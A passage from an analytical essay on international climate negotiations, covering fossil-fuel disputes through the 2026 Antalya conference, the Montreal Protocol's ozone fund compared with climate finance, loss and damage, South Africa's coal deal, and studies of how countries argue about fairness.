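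If countries keep their pledges, the world will warm by 2.6°C this century, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). Under the policies governments have adopted, it will warm by 2.8°C, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026). The previous autumn, UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) gave a lower projection for pledges, 2.3 to 2.5°C. The American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement probably explains part of the increase, since UNEP expected it to add about 0.1°C.

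### Coal, oil and gas

Because the pledges were too small, governments that wanted more began to press for common commitments on particular fuels. The yearly conferences adopt political decisions that cover all countries, so a commitment on coal in such a decision brings back step 2 of the charge, a rule that limits everyone's means of growth.

At the 2021 Glasgow climate conference, the draft decision called for a "phase-out" of coal power from plants that do not capture their carbon dioxide. India's environment minister, Bhupender Yadav, asked how developing countries could promise this while they still had to deal with poverty. In the last minutes, India, with China's support, got the wording changed to "phase down". The Marshall Islands and Switzerland protested but let the decision pass, and the conference president, Alok Sharma, apologised, close to tears. India objected partly because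 the draft singled out coal, which India depends on, and left gas alone, although the United States and Europe had moved much of their electricity to it. A year later, India proposed phasing down all fossil fuels. About 80 countries backed the proposal, but the final decision did not include it.

At Dubai in 2023, governments went further and called on all countries to contribute to "transitioning away from fossil fuels in energy systems", in a "just, orderly and equitable manner". Each country could decide how, and another paragraph of the decision accepted a role for "transitional fuels", which most people took to mean gas. The United States was by then producing more crude oil than any country ever had, which made it easy to ask why poorer producers should stop first. But Anne Rasmussen of Samoa, representing the small island states, said that the decision did not go far enough and that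 the conference president had gavelled it through before they were in the room.

The Dubai decision contained no schedule. At Belém in 2025, more than 80 countries asked for a "roadmap" to carry it out, but oil exporters and several large developing countries opposed this. The final document contained no firm commitment to give up fossil fuels, as Daily Sabah's *COP31 in Türkiye seen as opportunity to revive climate action* reports. Brazil, which chaired the conference, then wrote a roadmap on its own authority. In it, Brazil asks each country to make a national plan for the transition, according to Das (2026) in *COP30 fossil fuel roadmap calls for national transition plans*.

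The Antalya conference ended on 22 November 2026, two days late, without an overall political decision. According to Das's *COP31 ends with no major deal* (2026), the last draft, called the "Antalya Pact", reaffirmed the 1.5°C goal and proposed that electricity should provide 35% of the energy people use by 2035. It also called for capturing billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide but did not mention moving away from fossil fuels. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, the United Kingdom and several countries vulnerable to climate change rejected the draft. Darragh O'Brien, the Irish minister who spoke for the EU, called the omission of fossil fuels "unconscionable", according to the Associated Press's *In their own words* (2026). Vanuatu also objected to the omission.

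Accounts differ on who was to blame. European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) blames a small group of countries for blocking any language on fossil fuels and credits a majority with refusing a text without it. In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (2026), written for the Third World Network, Chatterjee and Kung instead blame an EU threat to walk out. They say more than 100 countries did not support including the roadmap: the Like-Minded Developing Countries, the Arab and African groups, and some of the small islands and least developed countries.

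Both accounts are partisan, and the second relies heavily on unnamed sources. It also counts blocs as united even though some of their members had sided with the EU. Still, it is hard to believe that only "a small group" opposed the roadmap. Many developing countries were evidently willing to accept a pact that didn't mention fossil fuels, though fewer were determined to block one that did.

Chatterjee and Kung report that behind closed doors, one developing country made the familiar argument that the EU's demand was hypocritical because Europe had turned to Africa for gas, and developed countries were making fossil fuel deals even during the conference. In public, Yadav insisted that the Global South could not bear the burden of historical emissions, according to Hindustan Times' *Global South cannot bear burden of historical emissions* (2026). India also refused to join the electrification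 pledge, which around 80 countries signed outside the formal talks. Das attributes the refusal to economic concerns.

The roadmap was voluntary and left the plans to each country, so it could hardly have forced Nigeria or Iraq to close an oil field. Its opponents feared the signal it would send to investors and customers, who may react to a global decision against oil even if it binds no one. Making the roadmap voluntary or letting countries set their own targets doesn't protect oil exporters from that reaction.

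Governments adopted some narrower decisions at Antalya, including one on a mechanism to help workers and communities through the move to clean energy. They could not agree on guidance about what an NDC should contain, so that item passes automatically to the next conference.

### The American withdrawals

President Donald Trump has taken the United States out of the Paris Agreement twice. The first exit took effect in November 2020, and the country rejoined within months under his successor, Joe Biden. The second took effect on 27 January 2026, a year after Trump's government gave notice.

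In January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to leave the UNFCCC as well. Withdrawal takes effect a year after the United Nations receives formal notice, so the country could not leave before January 2027. Leaving the convention matters more in the long run than leaving the Paris Agreement, because only parties to the convention can belong to the agreement, and American lawyers disagree about whether a later president could rejoin the convention without a new Senate vote.

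Other governments had changed "shall" to "should" so that the United States could join without Senate approval. A firmer commitment might not have kept it in, since the Senate approved the UNFCCC in 1992 and that did not stop Trump from withdrawing from it. For developing countries, the departures confirm a suspicion that goes back to Kyoto, because the country with the largest carbon debt twice obtained terms to suit its domestic politics and then did not stay.

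### Whether Paris weakened the principle

Critics of Paris argue that the principle no longer constrains anyone, because every country applies it to itself. A rich country can choose a weak target and call it fair without breaking any rule. The "national circumstances" qualifier from Beijing also helps rich countries, because it can cover an aging population or a large coal industry. The UNFCCC's preamble records that developed countries caused most past emissions, but the Paris Agreement has no such statement.

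The lawyers Christina Voigt and Felipe Ferreira argued in 2016 that Paris had made differentiation "dynamic". A country's responsibilities now grow with its means, and every country's plan, rich or poor, must reflect its "highest possible ambition". Their view is supported by the fact that Kyoto's stricter version was already failing, as its second period covered countries with only about 15% of the world's emissions.

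Self-set targets have also let some developing countries graduate to absolute emissions cuts, which Kyoto's list prevented. In September 2025 China promised its first absolute cut, which would bring emissions 7 to 10% below their peak by 2035. Brazil and South Korea have made absolute pledges too. China's pledge is modest, and the country may well have been on course to meet it anyway. Still, proposals for a new list had never secured even that much from a large developing country.

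Warming projections offer weaker support. IISD's *New NDCs narrow emissions gap but gap remains large* reports UNEP's finding that the warming expected under current policies fell from just below 4°C in 2015 to just below 3°C in 2025. UNEP cautions that its methods changed between the two estimates. Cheaper solar and wind power would also have lowered emissions somewhat under any treaty.

The Paris Agreement probably saved differentiation as a practice, since it kept nearly every country in one system while their duties still differed. To do so, it gave up the admission that rich countries owe more because of their past emissions, an admission India still demands. Because each government sets its own target, the duty to provide money is the main binding obligation that still separates developed countries from the rest, so much of the argument about fairness has moved to finance.

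## Paying for compliance: the ozone fund and climate finance

Rich countries have twice made major promises to pay poorer ones for accepting an environmental limit. The first came with the Montreal Protocol of 1987, a treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields life on Earth from most of the sun's ultraviolet light. The sums were small, most of the money arrived, and countries have phased out nearly all the chemicals. The second promise, climate finance, is for hundreds of times more money, and governments disagree about how much of the promise rich countries have kept.

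### India and China stay out

The main chemicals were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used to cool refrigerators, blow insulating foam and fill spray cans. Rich countries consumed 88% of the CFCs while having less than a quarter of the world's people (Pfluger 2010, *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*). No country had industrialised by using CFCs, so step 1 of the ladder-kicking charge was weaker here than for coal. But Chinese and Indian households were just starting to buy refrigerators, and CFCs were the cheapest safe way to make them.

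As adopted in 1987, the Montreal Protocol required rich countries to halve their CFC use by the end of the century. Under Article 5, developing countries that used less than 0.3 kg per person could postpone the cuts for ten years and increase their use up to that level in the meantime. Roeben and Amakoromo point out that every member still had binding duties with deadlines. The Kyoto Protocol later exempted developing countries from binding cuts altogether.

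Still, the delay was long enough to defeat the treaty. China and India together had nearly 2 billion people. At 0.3 kg each, they would have used almost 600,000 tonnes a year, more than half of world consumption in 1988.

Neither country joined. India's government thought those who had caused the damage should repair it. It also feared that Indian companies would have to buy the substitutes from the same Western firms that had sold the world CFCs. Some of these substitutes were only transitional, so India might have to pay for a second change a few decades later. Indian critics called this "green imperialism", which is the motive version of the charge. China was more interested in the price. It proposed a global fund, paid for entirely by industrialised countries, to provide free substitutes. Pfluger quotes a Chinese official who accepted that China would suffer most from a damaged ozone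 layer, but said it would go on making the chemicals because the call for modernisation was "so irresistible".

### The London bargain

The members met in London in June 1990 to strengthen the treaty. They agreed that rich countries would stop using CFCs altogether by 2000 and developing countries ten years later. In return, rich countries would pay into a new Multilateral Fund. The amended treaty, which UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) reprints, has several provisions that make the payment more than a statement of goodwill:

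- The fund must meet "all agreed incremental costs" of developing countries' compliance, and contributions must come on top of other aid.
- Rich countries divide the bill by the scale they use for the United Nations budget, with a ceiling of 25% for any one country.
- Seven developing and seven developed countries run the fund. If they cannot agree, a decision needs two thirds of the votes and a majority in each group, so neither side can outvote the other.
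- A developing country that cannot comply because the money or technology has not come may notify the treaty's secretariat. Until the members have met to decide what to do, nobody can start proceedings against it.

The last provision follows a sentence saying that developing countries' compliance "will depend" on the help they receive. Two years later, negotiators copied the idea into Article 4.7 of the UNFCCC but left out the procedure.

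The treaty also penalised countries that stayed outside. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. They were also to ban imports from non-members of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. A country that refused to join would therefore lose its foreign suppliers and many of its customers.

India's delegate said in London that the original text had discriminated against developing countries and that the new one met many of their concerns. China joined in June 1991, and India a year later. The fund's budget began at $160 million for three years, with up to $80 million more if other countries joined. According to Hansard (1991), the meeting that welcomed China's decision also raised the total to $200 million.

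Pfluger concludes that the money, the technology and the threat of trade penalties together changed both countries' calculations. The threat seems to have mattered a good deal to India, since its officials were reluctant even after London. India's signature is therefore weaker evidence than China's that the payment answered the country's objections.

The donors avoided promising similar funds in future. One major contributor told the London meeting that nobody should treat the fund as a precedent for other negotiations, "where conditions might well be different", and a clause in the amended treaty has much the same effect.

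### What the fund pays for

An incremental cost is the extra cost of meeting a treaty duty, compared with what the country would have done without it. For a factory, the fund's rules amount to this:

- incremental cost = cost of converting the factory + extra running costs for a limited period − any savings from the new process

UNIDO's *Investment Project for phasing out of CFC's at Gacol Nigeria Ltd* breaks down one funding request. UNIDO, the United Nations' industrial development organisation, asked for $532,450 to convert a Nigerian refrigerator maker and $2,822 for six months of extra running costs. Adding 13% for its own overheads brought the total to $604,857.

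A larger project, at the Chinese refrigerator maker Huari, shows what the money bought. UNIDO's *Ozone-friendly industrial development* (2003) reports that Huari made 312,000 refrigerators and freezers in 1995, using one CFC as the coolant and another to blow the foam in the walls. The company decided to replace the CFCs with isobutane and cyclopentane, which do not harm the ozone layer but catch fire easily. The project therefore paid for gas alarms, ventilation and fire extinguishers as well as new charging and welding machines. It also converted three foaming machines, and German experts taught Huari's engineers to redesign the products. Huari paid for a new building itself.

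The conversion ended the use of 338 tonnes of CFCs. At the fund's average of $12.17 per kilogram for refrigeration projects, this would be a one-time cost of about $4.1 million, or $13 for each appliance Huari made in a year. Isobutane also needs a different compressor, so a separate project spent $1.49 million converting Jiaxipera, the factory that supplied the compressors.

Huari's exports afterwards rose from $50,000 to $2 million. These figures come from UNIDO's account of its own work, and Chinese manufacturing exports were rising generally in those years, but the limit on CFCs did not stop Huari from growing.

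The fund is meant to leave a company where it would have been without the ozone rules, and it does not pay for improvements in quality. Many developing countries had hoped for more. In practice, the cost of complying is hard to separate from the cost of improvements, because a new machine is usually better than the one it replaces.

The fund also paid companies to stop making CFCs. According to edie's *India gets $82 million to help get rid of CFCs*, India's producers received compensation for keeping to production ceilings that fell each year until 2010. The $82 million works out at less than $4 per kilogram of yearly output, based on production of at most 22,588 tonnes in 1999.

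India had been right about the transitional substitutes. Many companies replaced CFCs with HCFCs, which do less damage to the ozone layer but still some, or with HFCs, which do none but are powerful greenhouse gases. The treaty's members later decided to eliminate HCFCs too, and in 2016 they agreed in the Kigali Amendment to cut HFCs by 80% or more. The fund was still there to pay for these later changes. The Bangladeshi manufacturer Walton has needed help replacing both. Green Cooling Initiative's *success story phase out of hcfc 141b* describes how it stopped using an HCFC in its foam by 2014, and a few years later the company was replacing the HFC in its cooling circuits. Huari had avoided both steps by going straight to isobutane and cyclopentane.

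By the end of 2025 governments had pledged $5.14 billion to the fund, and it had paid out $3.90 billion, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. The fund has approved more than 10,000 projects in 144 countries. The Ozone Secretariat, which serves the treaty's members, puts the reduction in ozone-depleting substances at 99.5%. CFCs also trap heat, and UNDP's *Past Successes and Future Opportunities* repeats an estimate by The Economist that the treaty prevented the equivalent of at least 130 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 1989 and 2013, far more than even the most favourable studies credit to Kyoto.

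Compliance has sometimes lapsed. In 2018 scientists found that someone was emitting large amounts of a banned CFC, and later traced much of it to eastern China, where foam makers had apparently been using it illegally. The emissions fell sharply after the government intervened. EIA (2026), a briefing by an environmental campaign group, lists five countries that missed their 2025 target for HCFCs. The Central African Republic exceeded its limit by the most, about 50%, and had no approved plan to phase the chemicals out.

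### Why ozone was easier

Few companies made CFCs. China had twelve factories and India four, and the American company DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's supply. The fund could negotiate with producers one by one, though it later had to find ways to reach thousands of small workshops that used the chemicals.

Substitutes were available, or soon would be. UNDP says the large chemical companies chose to join the effort rather than fight it. This is a little generous, since DuPont had spent years calling substitutes costly and unrealistic. But once it expected limits in the United States, it had good reason to want them everywhere. Refrigerator owners barely noticed the change. Companies that mine coal mostly don't make solar panels, so they wouldn't profit from a switch to substitutes as DuPont could.

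The cost was also modest. The United States' share of the first budget was $13.3 million a year, about five cents per American. Everything the fund has paid out since 1991 would cover two weeks of the climate finance that rich countries promised in 2009 to provide each year.

Pfluger adds that every country eventually had to reach zero, so there was no lasting allowance to divide. In the climate talks, governments have to argue over who may use the remaining carbon budget, and a payment that settled the argument would have to be enormous. The trade penalties would also be harder to copy. Banning trade in a few dozen chemicals and the products that contain them is manageable, but nearly all traded goods involve burning some fossil fuel.

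### The hundred billion dollars

At the 2009 Copenhagen conference, developed countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020 to help developing countries cut emissions and adapt to a warmer climate. They did not calculate the figure from any country's costs, and they did not divide it among themselves, so no single country could break the promise. They also left open what would count, as the money could be public or private and come from "a wide variety of sources".

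The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, tracks the total. It counted $83.3 billion for 2020 and $89.6 billion for 2021. The total passed the goal in 2022, two years late, at $115.9 billion. About $92 billion of this was public money, which governments provided directly or through development banks. Most of the rest was private investment that public money helped attract.

Oxfam, the anti-poverty charity, estimated the real value of the 2022 money at only $28 billion to $35 billion. Oxfam left out private investment and made two large deductions from the public money.

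The first deduction is for loans, which made up over two thirds of the public money and which the OECD counts at face value. Suppose a rich country lends $100 million at 2% interest, to be repaid in equal instalments over 20 years:

- yearly repayment: about $6.1 million
- value today of all 20 repayments, if money is worth 5% a year: about $76 million
- value of the gift inside the loan: about $24 million

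The OECD's climate finance total includes the full $100 million, whereas Oxfam would count about $24 million. But the smaller figure depends on the interest rate used for comparison. For a government that would otherwise have to borrow at 12%, the repayments are worth only $46 million today, so the loan saves it $54 million. Oxfam's method is therefore a fair measure of what the donor gives up, but it can understate what the recipient gains.

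Oxfam also deducts aid whose climate purpose is exaggerated. A donor may report a whole water project as climate finance even if only half of it concerns the climate. Reuters found in 2023 that Japan had counted a coal power station in Bangladesh, and that Italy had counted support for a company opening chocolate and ice cream shops in Asia. Most donors also pay for climate projects out of their ordinary aid budgets. Under the UNFCCC, the money should be "new and additional", but the parties never agreed on what the money should be additional to, so a ministry that moves aid from schools to solar panels can report more climate finance without giving more aid.

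The ozone fund avoided most of these disputes. It had one account, made mostly grants, and approved each project against a list of eligible costs. If climate finance is supposed to compensate countries for accepting a limit, Oxfam's figure is more accurate than the OECD's, because a loan that a country has to repay covers only part of its extra cost.

The Wire's *Who Owns Tomorrow's Emissions?*, by two researchers at an Indian think tank, takes the complaint further by arguing that rich countries share responsibility for emissions that developing countries have yet to produce. It argues that countries such as India would have built cleaner power stations earlier if the money had come on time. This is plausible for a country that wanted to build wind farms and could not borrow cheaply, but it is difficult to measure how much of a coal plant's future emissions would be due to a loan that a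 rich country didn't make years earlier.

### Three hundred billion, and who should pay it

At Baku in November 2024, governments replaced the old goal with one of at least $300 billion a year by 2035, with developed countries "taking the lead". They also called on "all actors" to work towards $1.3 trillion a year. Developing countries had asked for $1.3 trillion to be the main goal.

The new promise is smaller than it looks. With inflation of 2.5 to 3% a year, $300 billion in 2035 will buy what about $220 billion bought in 2024. Governments may also count all the development banks' climate lending, including the part backed by capital from China, India and Brazil. The banks expected their lending to poorer countries to reach $120 billion a year by 2030, which would cover a large part of the goal before counting any aid approved by parliaments.

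The conference president declared the decision adopted before India could speak. India's delegate, Chandni Raina, then rejected it, calling the document "little more than an optical illusion". She objected to the amount, the date and the president's disregard of her request to speak, but the decision stood.

A second dispute was over who should pay. Only the 23 rich countries in Annex II are obliged to, and that list leaves out China, South Korea, Singapore and the Gulf states. The EU and the United States wanted the richer and more polluting of these to contribute. China and the G77 refused any new obligation, and the final text only "encourages" developing countries to give voluntarily.

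The Wire answers that large developing countries already pay. China reports more than $24.5 billion in climate-related project funds since 2016, and India has extended $12 billion in credit to African countries. But India's credit lines finance all kinds of development, and neither country's figures go through an outside review like the OECD's.

If countries paid in proportion to their income above $10,000 per person, China would owe about $24 billion of the $300 billion each year, nearly as much as it reports for the whole period since 2016. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates would each owe between $2 billion and $4 billion a year, and India would owe nothing. The United States would owe more than $100 billion, but the most it has reported for any year is about $11 billion. So there is a good case that China and the Gulf states should pay, but the United States is badly placed to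 make it.

### Loss and damage

Negotiators use "loss and damage" to mean harm that people can no longer prevent or adapt to, such as a flooded island or a harvest lost to drought. Unlike other climate finance, money for loss and damage pays for the effects of other countries' emissions, and the recipient does not have to limit anything in return. This makes it much closer to compensation, which is why rich countries have resisted it.

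In 1991, Vanuatu proposed an insurance scheme with premiums paid by industrialised countries. The 2015 Paris Agreement gave loss and damage from climate change its own article. At American insistence, the decision accompanying the agreement states that this article "does not involve or provide a basis for any liability or compensation". That sentence limits only claims under the article, and the small islands have always held that the article leaves their rights under general international law untouched.

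At Sharm el-Sheikh in 2022, governments agreed to create a loss and damage fund, which rich countries had opposed for most of the conference. They settled its rules a year later in Dubai. Payments into it are voluntary. John Kerry, then the American climate envoy, told Congress in 2023 that the United States would "under no circumstances" pay reparations.

In *COP27 and Imperialism*, written just after the Sharm el-Sheikh summit, the philosopher Zeyad El Nabolsy (2022) thought it highly unlikely that the most vulnerable countries would get a substantial say in running the fund, and accused Western countries of using it to divide developing countries from China. The prediction was too pessimistic, because developing countries hold 14 of the 26 seats on the board. But they had to accept the World Bank, where rich countries have most of the votes, as the fund's host for its first years, and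 how much their majority on the board matters depends on how much money the fund has to distribute.

By the Belém conference in November 2025, governments had pledged just under $800 million to the loss and damage fund and paid in about half. The fund opened its first call for proposals there, worth $250 million, and had not yet financed a project. The economists Anil Markandya and Mikel González-Eguino estimated in 2018 that losses in developing countries would reach $290 billion to $580 billion a year by 2030. The pledges would cover about one day of losses at the lower figure. Such estimates are very uncertain, because they depend on how much countries adapt and on how one values a lost village, but no reasonable correction would close a gap this large.

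### Technology and patents

India asked for technology as well as money in 1990, and the London amendment promised both. Members must take "every practicable step" to transfer the best substitutes on "fair and most favourable conditions". Governments cannot easily keep such a promise, because companies own most of the technology. When the Indian chemical firm SRF tried to license the process for a leading CFC substitute, it was reportedly quoted $25 million, and it eventually developed its own process. The fund could at least pay for a licence if the owner was willing to sell, because its list of eligible costs includes patents and royalties.

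In the climate talks, India and others proposed letting governments override patents on clean technology, as they sometimes can for medicines, or having a public fund buy out the patents. The United States and other rich countries refused, arguing that companies would invent less. The parties instead created a technology committee and an advice centre, neither of which can make a company share its technology.

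Patents have probably mattered less than either side expected. Solar panels, wind turbines and gas plants compete with each other, which limits what any patent holder can charge, whereas a new medicine often has no substitute. Chinese companies learned to make solar panels by buying production machines from Europe and America and hiring engineers who had trained abroad. They then sold panels cheaply to countries such as Pakistan. Countries can now mostly buy the clean technology they want to use, but those that want to manufacture it face more serious obstacles than patents, such as Chinese competition and trade secrets, which a patent waiver would not remove.

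### South Africa's coal deal

A newer approach is to agree on a funding package with one country. South Africa gets more than four fifths of its electricity from coal. At the 2021 Glasgow climate summit, France, Germany, Britain, the United States and the EU offered it $8.5 billion over three to five years to close old coal plants sooner, build cleaner power plants and help the miners. They called the deal a Just Energy Transition Partnership, and Indonesia, Vietnam and Senegal later signed similar ones.

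The detailed terms came out a year later:

| Form | Share of the $8.5 billion |
|---|---|
| Grants | 4% |
| Loans below market rates | 63% |
| Commercial loans | 18% |
| Guarantees | 15% |

South Africa estimated in its own plan that it needed about $98 billion of investment over five years, so the offer covered less than a tenth. The first large sum, €600 million from France and Germany, was a pair of cheap loans to the treasury, which saved South Africa interest. But retraining workers at a closing plant requires grants, because it generates no income to repay a loan.

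The state power company, Eskom, closed the Komati coal plant in October 2022, while the country was suffering daily power cuts. Jobs disappeared faster than the promised solar farm and training centre arrived, and ministers began to call the closure a mistake. The government then postponed the closure of several other plants, mainly because it feared more power cuts.

Other donors joined and raised the total to almost $14 billion, but in March 2025 the United States withdrew, along with more than $1 billion in finance it had promised. By then, less than half of the money had reached South Africa.

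### Limits now, money later

The Komati plant cannot easily reopen, but a donor can vote to cancel next year's payment. Economists call this a commitment problem. Even if a government promises money sincerely, the recipient can foresee that the donor's next government may see no reason to pay once the plant has closed and the donor has what it wanted.

Suppose replacing a coal plant costs a country an extra $100 million now, and donors promise $10 million a year for ten years. If there is a 10% chance each year that an election abroad ends the payments permanently, the country should expect to receive only about $59 million. It would have good reason to ask for more, ask for the money first, or keep the plant. Conditional climate plans are one way to ask for the money first, though the emissions continue while the country waits.

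One chance in ten may be optimistic. Barack Obama pledged $3 billion to the Green Climate Fund, the UNFCCC's main fund, in 2014. His government paid $1 billion before Trump stopped the payments. Joe Biden's government paid another $1 billion and pledged more. In 2025 Trump cancelled the $4 billion still outstanding. Britain and Germany cut their aid budgets the same year, even though their governments support climate action.

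The ozone fund depended on the same parliaments. UNEP's *Report of the 4th Meeting of the Parties* records a 1992 complaint that "a great many countries" had not paid their contributions. Developing countries were worried because rich countries also wanted to speed up the phase-out. In 1999 India was unhappy with its allocation, according to India Environment Portal's *Ozone protection*. But developing countries kept to the treaty, and a few features of the bargain seem to explain why they could rely on the money.

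The order of events probably mattered most. The fund started work in 1991, and the first limit on developing countries' CFCs, a freeze, did not apply until July 1999. By then the fund had paid out $876 million in 110 countries. Governments could see factories in neighbouring countries get new machines years before they faced any limit themselves.

The treaty gave developing countries a recognised way to suspend their obligations if the money did not arrive. Donors had reason to avoid this, because skin cancer rates in Australia and America depended partly on what Indian factories did. Paying in instalments, as with India's CFC producers, protected both sides, since neither could lose more than about a year's worth of payments or production cuts if the other stopped.

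Every three years, a technical panel estimates what compliance will cost, and governments negotiate the Multilateral Fund's budget from that figure. According to the Fund's own list, the agreed budgets stayed at around half a billion dollars from 1994 until 2023, then rose to $965 million for 2024–26. A developing country could therefore make a fair guess at the next budget, which nobody could do with climate finance.

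Even this fund may be becoming less reliable. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports that the panel estimated needs of $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for 2027–29. In November 2026, governments agreed on $695 million. The Ozone Secretariat calls this adequate, but only $360 million is new money, and the rest is left over from earlier years. If projects have been slow to spend what they had, the smaller budget may do no harm. But developing countries have just begun to limit HFCs, and they agreed to do so on the understanding that the fund would pay.

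Climate negotiators could copy the ozone fund's instalments, equal votes and list of costs, but its timing would be much harder to copy. Developing countries received payments for eight years before their first limit took effect. That delay was acceptable for CFCs because these countries still used few of them. Eight years of carbon dioxide emissions at the present rate would be twice the remaining budget for 1.5°C.

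## Whether differentiation and payment reduced distrust

The ozone fund's early payments probably helped developing countries trust it. This is an inference from the countries' behaviour, because no one seems to have asked Indian or Chinese officials what they thought of Western motives before and after the first payments. The same evidence is missing for climate finance. Researchers have instead looked for distrust indirectly, through surveys, games played for real money, and what delegates say at meetings.

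### What the Annex I list did

In 2009, during the climate talks in Bangkok, the Indian activist Leela Raina wrote an article about why she shouldn't date "an Annex I guy", because he would not commit and would refuse to pay for dinner. Castro, Hörnlein and Michaelowa (2012), in *Constructed Peer Groups and Path Dependence in International Organizations*, cite her as a sign of how deep the divide between industrialised and developing countries had become. They wanted to know whether Annex I, the list of industrialised countries, had itself caused part of that divide.

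Rich countries with high emissions would have agreed with each other on many things even without a list. But the listed and unlisted countries overlap a good deal. In 2007, income per head ranged from $6,830 in Ukraine to more than $107,000 in Liechtenstein among the listed countries, and from $280 in Liberia to almost $79,000 in Qatar among the others. Researchers can therefore compare similar countries where one was listed and the other was not.

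Castro and colleagues studied the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's daily reports on about 90 days of talks from December 2007 to December 2009. They counted how often each of 173 countries and blocs publicly supported statements by nine prominent ones. After controlling for income, emissions, population, vulnerability to climate change and other characteristics, they found that being on the list made a significant difference to support for seven of the nine. Listed countries backed the EU and Russia more often than similar unlisted countries did, and backed China, India, Tuvalu, the small islands' alliance and the African group less often. The largest effect was for Russia, where a listed country supported about 4 percentage points more of its statements. There was no clear effect for the United States or Saudi Arabia.

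A stricter test gave weaker support. Castro and colleagues estimated how likely each country was to be on the list, given its characteristics, and compared each listed country with the five unlisted ones whose likelihood was closest. Only about 39 countries had a suitable match, and seven or eight of those were on the list. The estimated effects mostly grew but became much less certain. The effects for the EU, China and the small islands' alliance were no longer statistically significant, while a weakly significant one appeared for Saudi Arabia.

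*The institutionalization of a cleavage* (Castro and Kammerer, 2021) used far more data, covering 62,097 occasions between 1995 and 2013 on which one country or bloc agreed or disagreed with another. In November 1999, for example, the EU suggested that all countries might limit their emissions at a later stage, and China and India answered that Annex I countries had the main responsibility. The coders recorded this as China and India each opposing the EU and agreeing with one another. Two members of the same group were 7 to 27% more likely to cooperate than two countries from different groups, after allowing for income, emissions, trade, aid, region and the countries' past dealings.

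The longer record also helps to explain why. The effect did not grow over the years, as it should have if delegates had gradually come to identify with their group. If they were protecting a privilege, the effect should have been strongest when the subject was emission cuts, since the list exempted developing countries from them. It was strongest there among the unlisted countries but not among the listed ones, probably because the EU wanted binding targets and the United States did not.

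In 1998 Argentina offered to take on an emission target voluntarily, but the rules allowed this only if it joined Annex I. Other developing countries defended their exemption from targets by fighting the idea, as India and China had opposed voluntary targets at Kyoto. Kazakhstan made a similar proposal and met the same resistance.

The unlisted countries are nearly the same as the members of the Group of 77, which is much older than the list, so some of what looks like an effect of the list in both studies may come from the group's older habit of solidarity. To check this, Castro and Kammerer also treated the Group of 77 as a coalition in its own right, and the effect of the list weakened but did not disappear. The effect was strongest on emission cuts, which is slight evidence that the list mattered, but developing countries might have been most united on that subject even without it.

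The records also cover only what delegates said in meetings open to observers, and delegates can agree in public without trusting each other. Still, judging by these results, Kyoto's form of differentiation probably drove the two sides somewhat further apart, by giving a very mixed group of countries one valuable thing to defend. Neither study covers the years after Paris, so we don't know whether dropping the list has helped. At Antalya in 2026, some vulnerable developing countries did side with the EU against other developing countries.

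### Whose rule is fair

Governments disagree about fairness partly because there are several reasonable rules and each would cost some countries little. In *On the Self-interested Use of Equity in International Climate Negotiations*, Lange, Löschel and colleagues (2009) studied how closely the rule a government defends follows from what that rule would cost it. In 2004 they emailed about 1,500 people involved in climate policy, and 230 replied. They asked how strongly respondents expected the EU, Russia, the United States, and the G77 and China to support each of four rules, so the answers are respondents' expectations rather than preferences stated by governments. Two of the rules, equal emissions per person and equal percentage cuts, divide up the permitted emissions. The other two divide the cost of the cuts, either in proportion to current emissions ("polluter pays") or in proportion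 to income ("ability to pay").

Lange and colleagues also used an energy model to project what each rule would cost each party in 2020.

| Party | Cheapest rule in the projection | Rule that most respondents thought it backed strongly |
|---|---|---|
| EU | polluter pays | polluter pays (78%) |
| Russia | equal percentage cuts | equal percentage cuts (54%) |
| United States | ability to pay | equal percentage cuts (61%) |
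| G77 and China | equal emissions per person | ability to pay (66%) |

The match is good for the EU and Russia and poor for the other two. But the projection assumed that developing countries would be much richer by 2020, which makes an ability-to-pay rule expensive for them and cheap for the United States. At 2004 incomes the reverse was true, so the preferences in the last two rows also look self-interested if people were thinking about conditions at the time. This is a reasonable defence of the hypothesis, but it also makes the hypothesis harder to refute.

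Official documents show a similar split. Climate Strategies' *Fairness in the eyes of parties to the Paris Agreement* counted how often governments appealed to different fairness principles in the three years before Paris. Australia, Canada, Russia and the United States appealed to capability in more than three quarters of their references to fairness. Brazil, China, India and Saudi Arabia mostly appealed to responsibility.

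Ordinary citizens seem to reason much as their governments do. In late 2009, around the time of the Copenhagen conference, Carlsson, Kataria and colleagues (2010), in *A Fair Share*, surveyed 909 Americans and 1,264 residents of four Chinese cities. They asked everyone to assume that the world had agreed to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 60%. Each person then chose four times between two options, which differed in the rule for sharing the cost and in what their own household would pay. From these choices one can calculate how much people value each rule, in dollars a year, compared with the average of all four. The table gives shares for groups of similar countries, such as the United States with Canada, and China with South Africa.

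| Rule | Share paid by the group with the US | Value to Americans | Share paid by the group with China | Value to Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current emissions | 42% | +$22 | 40% | −$154 |
| Income | 47% | +$9 | 29% | +$90 |
| Equal emissions per person | 55% | −$22 | 38% | −$78 |
| Past emissions | 67% | −$9 | 18% | +$141 |

Chinese respondents ranked the rules exactly from cheapest to most expensive for China. Americans nearly did the same for the United States, but they disliked equal emissions per person even more than the rule based on past emissions. More education did not make people more impartial. Americans with a university degree valued the current-emissions rule, the cheapest for the United States, at $34, twice as much as other Americans did.

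The Chinese respondents also cared far more. The gap between their best and worst rule was about $300 a year, or 2% of average household income in the sample, and about three times what the same people would pay for the 60% cut itself. Americans would pay some $340 for the cut, and only $44 separated their best rule from their worst. If these answers are even roughly representative, an American negotiator could easily underestimate how much the choice of rule matters to the other side. (The Chinese sample was entirely urban and unusually well educated, so villagers might have answered differently.)

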